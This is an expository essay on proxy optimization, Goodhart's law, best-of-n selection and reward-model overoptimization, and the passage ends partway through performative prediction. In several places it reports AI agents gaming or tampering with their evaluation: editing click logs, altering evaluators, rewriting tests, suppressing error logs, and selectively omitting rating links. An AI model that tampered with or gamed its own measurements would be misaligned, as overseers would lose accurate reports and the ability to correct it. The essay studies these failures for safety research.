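# Choosing among options versus intervening on the measurement in proxy optimization

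## Proxies, optimizers and what an action can affect

Proxy optimization is the pursuit of a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for the true goal, which is what the designer or principal wants but finds hard to measure. Schools raise test scores because they care about education, and people count their steps because they care about health. The optimizer is whoever or whatever pushes the proxy up, such as a ministry, a sorting program or a trained agent. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. This observation became known as Goodhart's law, and a Goodhart failure occurs when optimizing the proxy weakens or breaks its link to the true goal.

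How bad the failure gets depends partly on how strongly the optimizer optimizes the proxy and partly on its reach, meaning the parts of the world, including the measurement itself, that its actions can causally affect. A program that only sorts a fixed list can do no worse than return the worst ordering, but one that can also change the people it serves, or the file that stores their responses, can raise its score in ways that have little to do with the list.

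Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes true utility as a function u of n features of the world, and a typical proxy as a function û of only k of them, where k < n. For example, someone who values happiness and beauty but can measure only happiness might use happiness as the proxy. A proxy may also include every relevant feature but combine them too simply, as when x + y is used in place of αx + βy because nobody knows the weights. Or it may measure something that people don't value for its own sake but believe is correlated with what they do value.

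### A news page with three degrees of reach

Suppose a news site uses a program, the ranker, to order the ten headlines on its front page. The publisher wants readers to be better informed but can't measure that every morning, so it has the ranker maximize clicks. Each click sends a record to a log file, and at midnight a script counts the day's records and returns the total. The script is the evaluator, meaning the person, program or model that turns what happened into a score. The data pipeline carries clicks to the log, and from there to the script and any later retraining of the ranker.

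Three versions of the ranker differ only in reach.

The order-only ranker receives ten finished headlines and returns them in one of 3,628,800 possible orders. These orders are its option set, meaning the outputs or actions it can choose from. The ranking does not change readers' tastes. Each order has an expected number of clicks, which already accounts for a headline getting more clicks at the top, and an expected value to readers. The ranker can pick a bad order, but its past choices don't change either figure for any order.

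The taste-shaping ranker fills the same ten slots, but its readers come back daily and get used to what they see. If celebrity stories sit at the top for three months, more readers come looking for them, and a page full of them gets more clicks in April than it would have in January. The log accurately records real clicks, and there are more of them because the readers have changed. This is steering, which means improving a score by changing the measured population or outcome rather than by learning about it.

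The log-editing ranker can do all this and can also write to the click log. It may have write access for a routine reason, such as removing duplicate records. With one line of code, it can add a million fake clicks to the log, which greatly increases the midnight count regardless of which headlines it chose.

Designers tend to assume the order-only case without noticing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that people who specify tasks commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. This assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator. Elsewhere, every specification has a physical form, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and the agent may be able to affect it. In the unscripted runs of *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), language-model agents doing machine-learning tasks tried to alter the evaluator in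 half of the episodes.

### Gaming and tampering

The order-only ranker and the log-editing ranker can both raise their scores without ranking better, but they need different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) distinguishes two such problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, while in reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward function can in principle fix gaming, but it may do nothing against tampering, because the agent bypasses or changes the function. To prevent tampering, designers have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback.

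On the news page, gaming the metric means putting an empty story with a teasing headline at the top. The publisher might count minutes of reading instead of clicks, which would help at least for a while. This change would not stop the ranker that edits the log, since it can add minutes as easily as clicks, but removing its write permission would.

Gaming means raising the score through permitted actions that do not serve the true goal, while leaving the measurement intact, and tampering means raising it by altering the evaluator, its inputs or the records it relies on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also excludes gaming from tampering, and it divides tampering by target. An agent can influence the reward function itself, for example by rewriting the counting script or corrupting the feedback that trains the function.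 It can also influence the information the function receives, as the ranker does when it edits the log. Whether an agent has any incentive to tamper depends on the causal paths from its actions to its score.

Tampering can also outlast the episode in which it happens. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that revise the code around them and keep the revisions, so a corrupted component passes to later versions and the damage can compound.

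The usage of "gaming" and "tampering" is not settled. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a tomato-watering agent that can step into a cell that changes its observations and raises its observed reward to the maximum. The paper classifies this as reward gaming, but under the definitions above it is tampering with an input. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts any action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, so its use of the term covers both.

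One of that study's tests is a borderline case. A model acts as a customer service agent for a startup and is told to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and satisfied, and others are belligerent and dissatisfied. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link with the belligerent customers. A model that does this doesn't forge ratings, but it decides which ones enter the data pipeline, so the average misrepresents the customers. Leaving out the link also violates the model's instructions, which moves the case closer to tampering. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes another borderline case, in which an agent leaves the evaluator's code alone but produces work that is harder for the evaluator to assess.

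Steering is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as tampering by present-day systems. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear distinction there between satisfying preferences and influencing them. Classification is difficult because the people in these examples are both the measuring instrument and part of the world being measured. The news page's readers, for instance, produce the clicks that make up the score, and they are also the part of the world that the publisher wants to improve. Shaping their tastes is tampering if they are treated as the instrument, but an ordinary effect of an action,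 accurately recorded, if they are treated as part of the world. Using a separate word for steering leaves open whether it is tampering.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a recent survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), classifies the same problems by what the model exploits: surface features such as length and flattery, shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning that earns the same score as real reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, and the environment, where an agent rewrites tests or suppresses error logs. Padding an answer requires no more access than ordering headlines, while rewriting a test requires the equivalent of write access to the log. The survey presents the list as an escalation that comes with growing capability, and also notes that models deployed as agents have more actions open to them. Capability and available actions are separate causes, since permission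 to write to a file lets even a very crude ranker append a line that a brilliant one without permission could not. The survey's list also has no obvious place for readers whose tastes drift.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Gaming and tampering describe what an optimizer does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) instead describes four mechanisms by which the statistical relationship between proxy and goal breaks down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper, each possible state s of a system has a value G(s) under the true goal and M(s) under the proxy, or metric. The optimizer, called the regulator, does not know enough to act on G, so it keeps the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Garrabrant had introduced the four mechanisms in an earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball.

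Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If M equals G plus random noise, a state with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive error, so its G is lower than its M. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. Some of the clicks on the news page's most-clicked headline came from a catchy verb or a slow morning. An order-only ranker has this problem whenever its proxy is inexact, and how much it loses depends on how the errors are distributed.

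Extremal failure occurs when a proxy value is so high that the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. On ordinary days, stories with more clicks may well be more informative, but a story with fifty times the usual clicks is more likely to be a hoax than a masterpiece. The order-only ranker can also fail this way if someone has put a hoax among its ten stories. If it could write its own headlines, it would encounter extreme click counts far more often, even though it could affect no more beyond the page than before.

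Causal failure occurs when an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height goes with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking acts on a shared cause of two test scores, and the scores then predict each other less well. An optimizer may also act on a variable between the goal and the metric, or set the metric itself, as a teacher does by changing the grades. An order-only ranker cannot intervene in any of these ways. Normally a well-reported story arouses interest, and interest produces the click, but the taste-shaping ranker cultivates the interest directly, and the log-editing ranker sets the metric.

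Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the other kinds by noting that it disappears if one samples a world in which the proxy is high instead of making the proxy high. Choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs avoids causal failure, because the choice does not affect how they perform.

Adversarial failure occurs when another agent exploits the optimizer's reliance on the proxy to pursue its own goal. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height. If the news site pays its writers by the click, they will learn to write teasers, which the ranker will promote. This can happen even if the ranker can only order headlines, because the writers are the ones who create the teasers.

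The label for an action can depend on which agent is treated as the optimizer, even though what the ranker can affect stays the same. Suppose the ranker edits the log. If the ranker is the optimizer, this is metric manipulation and therefore causal. If the publisher is the optimizer and has given the ranker, as a separate agent, an incentive, this is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, which they classify as adversarial. The name comes from a perhaps apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

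*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argues that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law at all. Seven-foot players are still better on average than 6′3″ players, so height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and selection has not made it worse. The objection has some force, since Garrabrant himself calls this the most benign of the four kinds and advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value when no other kind is present. The reply also argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and questions whether it should cover both an agent that corrupts its own reward reports and executives who inflate earnings statements to collect bonuses. Manheim agreed that the adversarial kind needed more work, and said that failures among several agents are all single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

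The four kinds are still in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them and ties the proxy to one component, the evaluator, which makes reward hacking a property of the evaluator rather than the agents. This is convenient when the evaluator is fixed, but it fits the taste-shaping ranker badly, because the midnight script counts correctly throughout and the problem lies in the readers, whose tastes the ranker changes.

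Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, connect the four kinds of Goodhart failure to gaming and tampering. They treat gaming as extremal. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent went in circles hitting the same reward blocks because this scored higher than following the track as the designers intended. They treat tampering as causal. The true objective U* influences the proxy U, but the agent finds another variable W that also influences U and changes W instead. They are less sure how to classify adversarial failure, since an adversary can exploit any gap between U* and U.

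### Selection and control

Krakovna and Kumar add that regressional and extremal failures matter more for selection, and causal failures more for control. The terms "selection" and "control" come from *Selection vs Control* (2019), where Demski argued that people use "optimizer" for two different things.

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that builds a candidate solution, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. A selection process can try any element of its search space. Trying one candidate does not change how good the next one is, and only the final output matters. The example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators and flies only once. Every adjustment it makes affects both the outcome and which later adjustments are possible.

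Selection and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and cannot take back a move, but it finds each move by searching through many possibilities and scoring them, which is selection. The search can be no better than the program's model of the game, and the controller's success depends on what happens on the board. In the other direction, engineers use search to design controllers, as when they train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation.

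Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact. Perfect feedback does not separate them, since many search algorithms have noisy feedback and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A better candidate is the difference between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm is judged only by its end result, even if it does badly for a million steps first, while an online algorithm is judged by every outcome along the way. But evolution by natural selection, which Demski regards as plainly a selection process, looks more like an online algorithm. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object.

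Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, one of a series of posts on the distinction, places gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, somewhere between selection and control. It moves from point to point, as a controller does, but in almost all applications it is still selection. Manheim also explains how causal failure differs from the other kinds. Someone who wants as much water as possible in a cup may overfill it, which is an extremal failure, or may break it against a wall while moving it to catch more water, which is a causal failure. The causal failure takes very little optimization pressure because it comes from disturbing a new variable rather than pushing an old one too far.

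Later in the series, Manheim argued that causal failures do the most harm in control. A pure controller cannot sample a point without going there, and if it has enough influence to change its surroundings, it may be unable to reset them and try again. Rocket engineers can simulate a thousand designs and test some on the ground with almost no lasting effect, but the launch happens once, and an unexpected causal effect during the flight can leave the guidance system relying on a model that no longer applies. Manheim allowed that selection can sometimes change what is being sampled too. For example, enough test launches would leave enough debris in orbit to endanger later tests.

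One reader replied in the comments that Goodhart's law might apply only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. A selection process has an explicit score, which can be compared with what its designers wanted. Observers infer what a controller is "trying" to do from the narrow range of outcomes it steers the world into, so there may be no proxy to compare with a true goal. If a controller does contain an explicit objective, the reader thought, it is probably planning by search, and the failure is a failure of the search. A causal failure would then be a kind of error in the controller's model of the world. The reader held this view weakly and soon withdrew part of it, and Manheim agreed that the subject was still confused.

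The reply matters less for cases like the news page, because the publisher wrote the proxy down. Anyone can therefore compare clicks with what readers learned, even if the ranker never searches through anything. The same reader had already made an exception for reinforcement learning, where the reward signal is explicit.

### How the optimizer searches and what it can touch

Manheim's argument requires that the controller get no second try and that it have enough influence to change its surroundings. The first condition concerns how the optimizer searches, and the second concerns its reach. The two often occur together in practice, which may be why people conflate them, but either can occur without the other. The news page provides an example of each combination.

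| | Order-only | Taste-shaping | Log-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Scores all 3,628,800 orders with a fixed model of clicks and publishes the best one | Simulates many three-month schedules, including the drift in readers' tastes, and runs the one with the most clicks | Scores many candidate programs by their simulated midnight count and runs the winner, which writes to the log |
| Control | Reorders the page minute by minute for visitors who come once | Reorders the page minute by minute for readers who come back daily | Works live, happens to write to the log, sees the count rise and does it again |

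The live ranker with one-time visitors is a case of control, even though nothing it does affects the next visitor. Demski considered almost exactly this problem, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and each machine's average payout stays the same however often it is played. The gambler's actions therefore don't change the later options, but Demski still classed the problem as control, because every pull is a real win or loss and the gambler must trade off exploring against sticking with the best machine so far.

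The simulated three-month schedule is the opposite case. The search itself doesn't affect readers, even if the ranker discards a million schedules. Once the publisher runs the winning schedule, readers' tastes begin to change, because the search selected a schedule that raises the score by changing them.

The opportunities for causal failure depend on the table's columns. The two order-only rankers cannot alter the readers or the log, however they search, but the other four can. The rows affect how the optimizer reaches a failure and what people can do about it. A selecting ranker can pick out a slow change in taste months ahead if its simulator includes one. A live ranker can discover the change only as it happens in real readers, and nobody can restore the tastes those readers had in January.

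The separation is not perfectly clean, because Demski's description of selection already rules out some kinds of reach by requiring that trying one candidate leave the others as good as they were. A ranker that tests its candidate orders on the site's regular readers breaks that rule if the tests change those readers' tastes, much as the rocket tests broke it with their debris. It helps to consider the reach of the trials separately from the reach of the optimizer's final output. Manheim made a similar point about oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. If an oracle is powerful enough and people rely on it, they act on its answers and can make irreversible changes, although people expect oracles to be safer than other systems because they choose an answer and affect nothing directly.

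## How far a proxy can mislead when the options are fixed

The order-only ranker can choose badly because it uses only the scores, even though its choice changes neither the scores nor the true values on its list. How badly it chooses depends on the errors, meaning the differences between score and true value, and especially on which options have the largest errors.

### Normal errors

Let V be an option's true value, X its error, and U = V + X its score. Suppose V and X are independent of each other and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer takes the option with the highest score. On average this gives:

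| Options on the list | Score of the pick | True value of the pick | Highest true value on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In every row, the top option's score is twice its true value, and the gap between them widens as the list grows. A longer list still gives a better pick, so it is right to keep choosing the option with the highest score, even though anyone who takes the scores at face value will get less than they expect every time.

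The halving follows from symmetry. V and X are independent and have the same distribution, so among options with the same score u, their averages are equal. Those averages add up to u, so each is u/2. The optimizer uses only the score, so this also holds for the winner. The sum of two independent standard normals has a standard deviation of √2, so the top score among 100 options averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55, and the pick's V averages half of that, 1.77. For any number of options, the pick's average V is 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what a perfect scorer would achieve. With 100 options, the pick is worse than the average option only about one time in a hundred.

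For normal errors of other sizes, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share of the winning score that is real value as Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is the value and X is the error. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, a tenth of the score is real. The best of 100 then scores 7.93 and is worth 0.79, which still beats a random pick. The best of 10,000 is worth more.

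Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the value V and the error X are independent. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the real share becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). They assume that the value varies more than the error, which keeps this share positive. Otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the top-scoring of 100 options is worth −1.02 on average, and the top-scoring of 10,000 is worth −1.57. In the normal case, then, whether selection helps or hurts doesn't depend on the number of options, so a proxy that helps with ten options and hurts with ten thousand must have some other pattern of errors.

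Majka and El-Mhamdi call the helpful normal case benign because raising the score threshold m weakens the correlation between score and value among the options above it, but still increases their average value. The correlation shrinks towards zero because nearly all the options above a very high threshold lie just above it, so the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to which is best.

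### The worst option as a floor

Whatever the errors look like, the optimizer returns something from the list, so the result cannot be worse than the worst option on it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculated exactly how close selection can come to this floor, using a generator with five possible outputs. The most common output makes up half of all draws and is worth 0. The best output makes up 16 percent and is worth 0.90. Two rare outputs, at 3.5 percent and 0.5 percent of draws, are worth 0.40 and 0.10. A single random draw is worth 0.31 on average.

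Wahi's first scorer ranks the outputs correctly except that it puts the two rare ones at the top, with the rarer one first. When the optimizer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward rises to 0.68 at n = 8. It then falls, because the rare outputs appear more often and are chosen whenever they do. At n = 100 the true reward is 0.29, slightly less than for a single random draw, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows.

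The second scorer gives its highest score to the common, worthless output. By n = 10 the optimizer returns that output 99.9 percent of the time, which puts it almost exactly at the floor. So little search is enough because the output that the scorer most overrates is already common.

A scorer can also be badly wrong without doing any damage, because only errors that change the ranking can affect the choice. If it overrates every output by the same amount, for example, the ranking and the choice stay correct.

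### When more selection makes the choice worse

Wahi's first scorer fails because its largest errors are at the top of its ranking. Heavy-tailed errors produce this pattern even when nobody designs the scorer that way. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so extreme values are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve.

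Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 99 options in 100 and adds a huge positive error to the rest. These errors vary widely in size and are unrelated to true value, which is standard normal, as before. If the list contains no errors, the optimizer picks the best option. Otherwise it picks the option with the largest error, whose true value is on average 0. With n options, the expected true value of the pick is therefore 0.99ⁿ times the expected highest true value on the list. It peaks at about 1.5 with 20 to 25 options, then falls to 0.92 with 100 and practically zero with 1,000, even though longer lists tend to contain better options.

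*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only the options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises, where each score is the option's true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining options approaches the average of the whole population, because very high scores almost always come from large errors rather than very good options. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit.

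If the options are independent draws from one source and their errors are independent of their true values, the pick is on average at least as good as a random draw, however heavy the tails. This is a higher floor than the worst option. It holds because, for a given error, a higher true value can only improve an option's chance of being picked. The pick can be worse than random on average, as it was for Wahi's optimizer, only if the errors are larger or more favourable for poor options.

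This kind of dependence can be hard to notice. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true value and has light tails throughout. The scorer is exact for options whose value is above 1 or below −1, and it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre options in between. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only their scores contain noise, and the average value of the highest-scoring options tends to zero.

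El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this to four outcomes, defined by what happens as the threshold on the score rises:

| Outcome | True value of what survives | Example |
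|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed value, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, while the correlation with the score fades | Normal value and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed value, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the value is low |

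Their strong case also complicates the idea that heavier tails are always worse. The value follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and low values tend to come with large errors. Within this family, the true value falls to 0 faster when the error's tail is lighter. The link between error and value causes the fall, and the thickness of the tail alone does not predict its speed.

A finite list has a highest score, so it cannot have a heavy tail. The theorems describe what happens as the list grows, but they are also a good guide to a finite list if its errors look heavy-tailed over the range the optimizer reaches.

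### How far best-of-n moves from its source

With language models, the list usually comes from the model itself. In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n candidate answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but the distribution of answers users see differs from the distribution of the model's ordinary output, which is called the base distribution.

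Researchers measure the difference between the best-of-n and base model distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each answer's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the base model, take the logarithm, and average the result over the answers that best-of-n returns. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, suppose u is an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over the percentiles, and the highest of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over these highest answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, the unit for natural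 logarithms. For n = 10,000 it is 8.21 nats, so taking a hundred times as many samples only a little more than doubles the divergence.

Earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n gets. The formula gives 3.62 for n = 100 because its derivation assumes that percentiles are continuous, which they are not with only two outputs. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, each of which is very improbable. At n = 100, it is off by at most 0.002 if no single answer has a probability above one in ten million.

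The bound limits how far the output moves, but it limits harm much less. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, best-of-n can change the average error by at most M√(d/2), where d is the divergence. The average error can never change by more than M anyway, so this result is informative only while d is below 2, or up to about n = 19. The problem is worse when the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some distributions then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base, because they put a tiny amount of extra probability on outputs with enormous scores.

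A more useful limit is that best-of-n can make a kind of output at most n times as common as it was in the base model, because the chance that any of n draws falls in a given category is at most n times the chance for one draw. If the base model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, best-of-100 returns one at most once in ten thousand runs, even if the scorer gives dangerous answers the highest possible score.

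### What happens with trained scorers

The scorer in these systems is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of how far one can optimize against such a model. Human labels were too expensive for the amount of data they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the "gold", or true, scores. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then selected answers with the proxies.

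The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is now the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked that it held at n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, it would take about five million samples to lose the whole gain. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more gently.

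Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true score cannot produce this hump, as Gao and colleagues also concluded. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so where it no longer helps.

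Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails as a possible explanation. They used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for texts with unusually high scores found only modest gains. If the errors were independent of the true score, such light tails should have prevented a decline, so they suspect that the errors depend on it. Gao and colleagues' example of length fits this explanation, since the overlong answers are both overrated and poor. But Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

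The experiment also did not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want, or cover manipulation of the proxy by the model producing the answers. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt such manipulation, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

### Four curve shapes, and more than four

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derived four shapes for the true reward as n grows. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or decline from the start. The shape depends on how the true reward varies along the proxy's ranking. If it increases near the bottom and decreases near the top, selection first raises the true reward by avoiding the bottom, then lowers it by concentrating on the top. The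 turning point can fall below n = 1, so that anyone drawing real samples sees only the decline, as with Wahi's second scorer.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are worth 1, and those above are worth 0 except the top one in a million, which are worth 1. The expected true reward is 0.49 for one draw, 0.92 for n = 5, 0.001 for n = 1,000 and almost 1 for n = 10 million, so the curve turns twice. The four shapes cover every case only if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. A curve that has peaked may therefore recover, and one that has risen up to n = 1,000 may still fall.

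Their experiments show that even a small disagreement between the proxy and the true reward can matter. In one, the proxy matched the true reward exactly except among the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, which it ranked in reverse. From about n = 50, a softer rule that didn't always choose the top-scoring answer achieved 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. A second experiment used trained proxies and noisy labels. With some proxies, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, which is the usual pattern. With others, selection lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

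### Measurements from 2026

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. With few samples the averages decide the contest, and with many samples the spreads do. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

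n* = exp((μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. If right answers score 1.5 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 90. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 66 million. Two scorers that look much alike in ordinary tests can therefore differ enormously in how much selection they can take. No heavy tail is needed, only a scorer that is less consistent about wrong answers.

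*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the OpenAI design with newer models and examined how the peak depends on the amount of training data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each of 128 test prompts they selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well.

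Aouad and colleagues also proved that in a simplified model the gain is limited by the smaller of log M and the divergence. The model is close to the normal example at the start of this section. Its optimizer picks among independent normal draws but learns about them only through comparisons. The model suggests that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, because having fewer leaves some of the scorer's information unused and having more selects for the scorer's errors.

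In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, also rose and then fell as standard best-of-n drew more answers. Accuracy kept improving with the paper's proposed method, which scores unfamiliar answers more pessimistically. In a robotics study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a larger n increasingly favoured candidate actions with over-optimistic scores. At n = 75, choosing among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error. The robot's options are only partly fixed. Each choice is among candidates that already have scores, but carrying one out changes the situation in which the next candidates arise.

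### What a fixed set guarantees

When the list of options is fixed, no scorer can do worse than pick the option with the lowest true value, and that worst case can be calculated before anyone chooses. It may still be terrible, because a large enough list may include something like a rare answer that exploits the person reading it. But if a designer removes an option from the list, it can no longer be chosen, however highly the scorer rates it.

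This assumes that neither the scores nor the values depend on the choice. Manheim and Garrabrant make the related point that when a regulator only selects, misunderstanding what causes what (for example, overlooking a shared cause of the metric and the goal) can worsen regressional or extremal failures but can't produce causal ones.

The errors are no longer fixed if choosing an option can change its score, as when one of the options is to edit the click log. Choosing can also change the options' values, in which case the value of the worst option isn't fixed either. The publisher could check all 3,628,800 front pages against the readers of January and find even the worst page acceptable. But three months of celebrity stories change the readers, and one of those same pages may then leave them worse off than any page would have in January.

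## Predictions that change the outcome they are scored on

The taste-shaping ranker changes its readers through what it shows them every day, but a forecaster can change people by publishing a single number. If a newspaper's forecasting system reports a 60 percent chance of a run on a local bank, some depositors will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Publishing forecasts is the system's only action, yet it affects the outcome that decides the system's score.

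Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, making that outcome either more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a self-fulfilling example, in which a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a self-negating example, in which a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described, so theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable.

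### Forecasts that come true after publication

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied separately in 1954. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows publication, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. At least one fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Because the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

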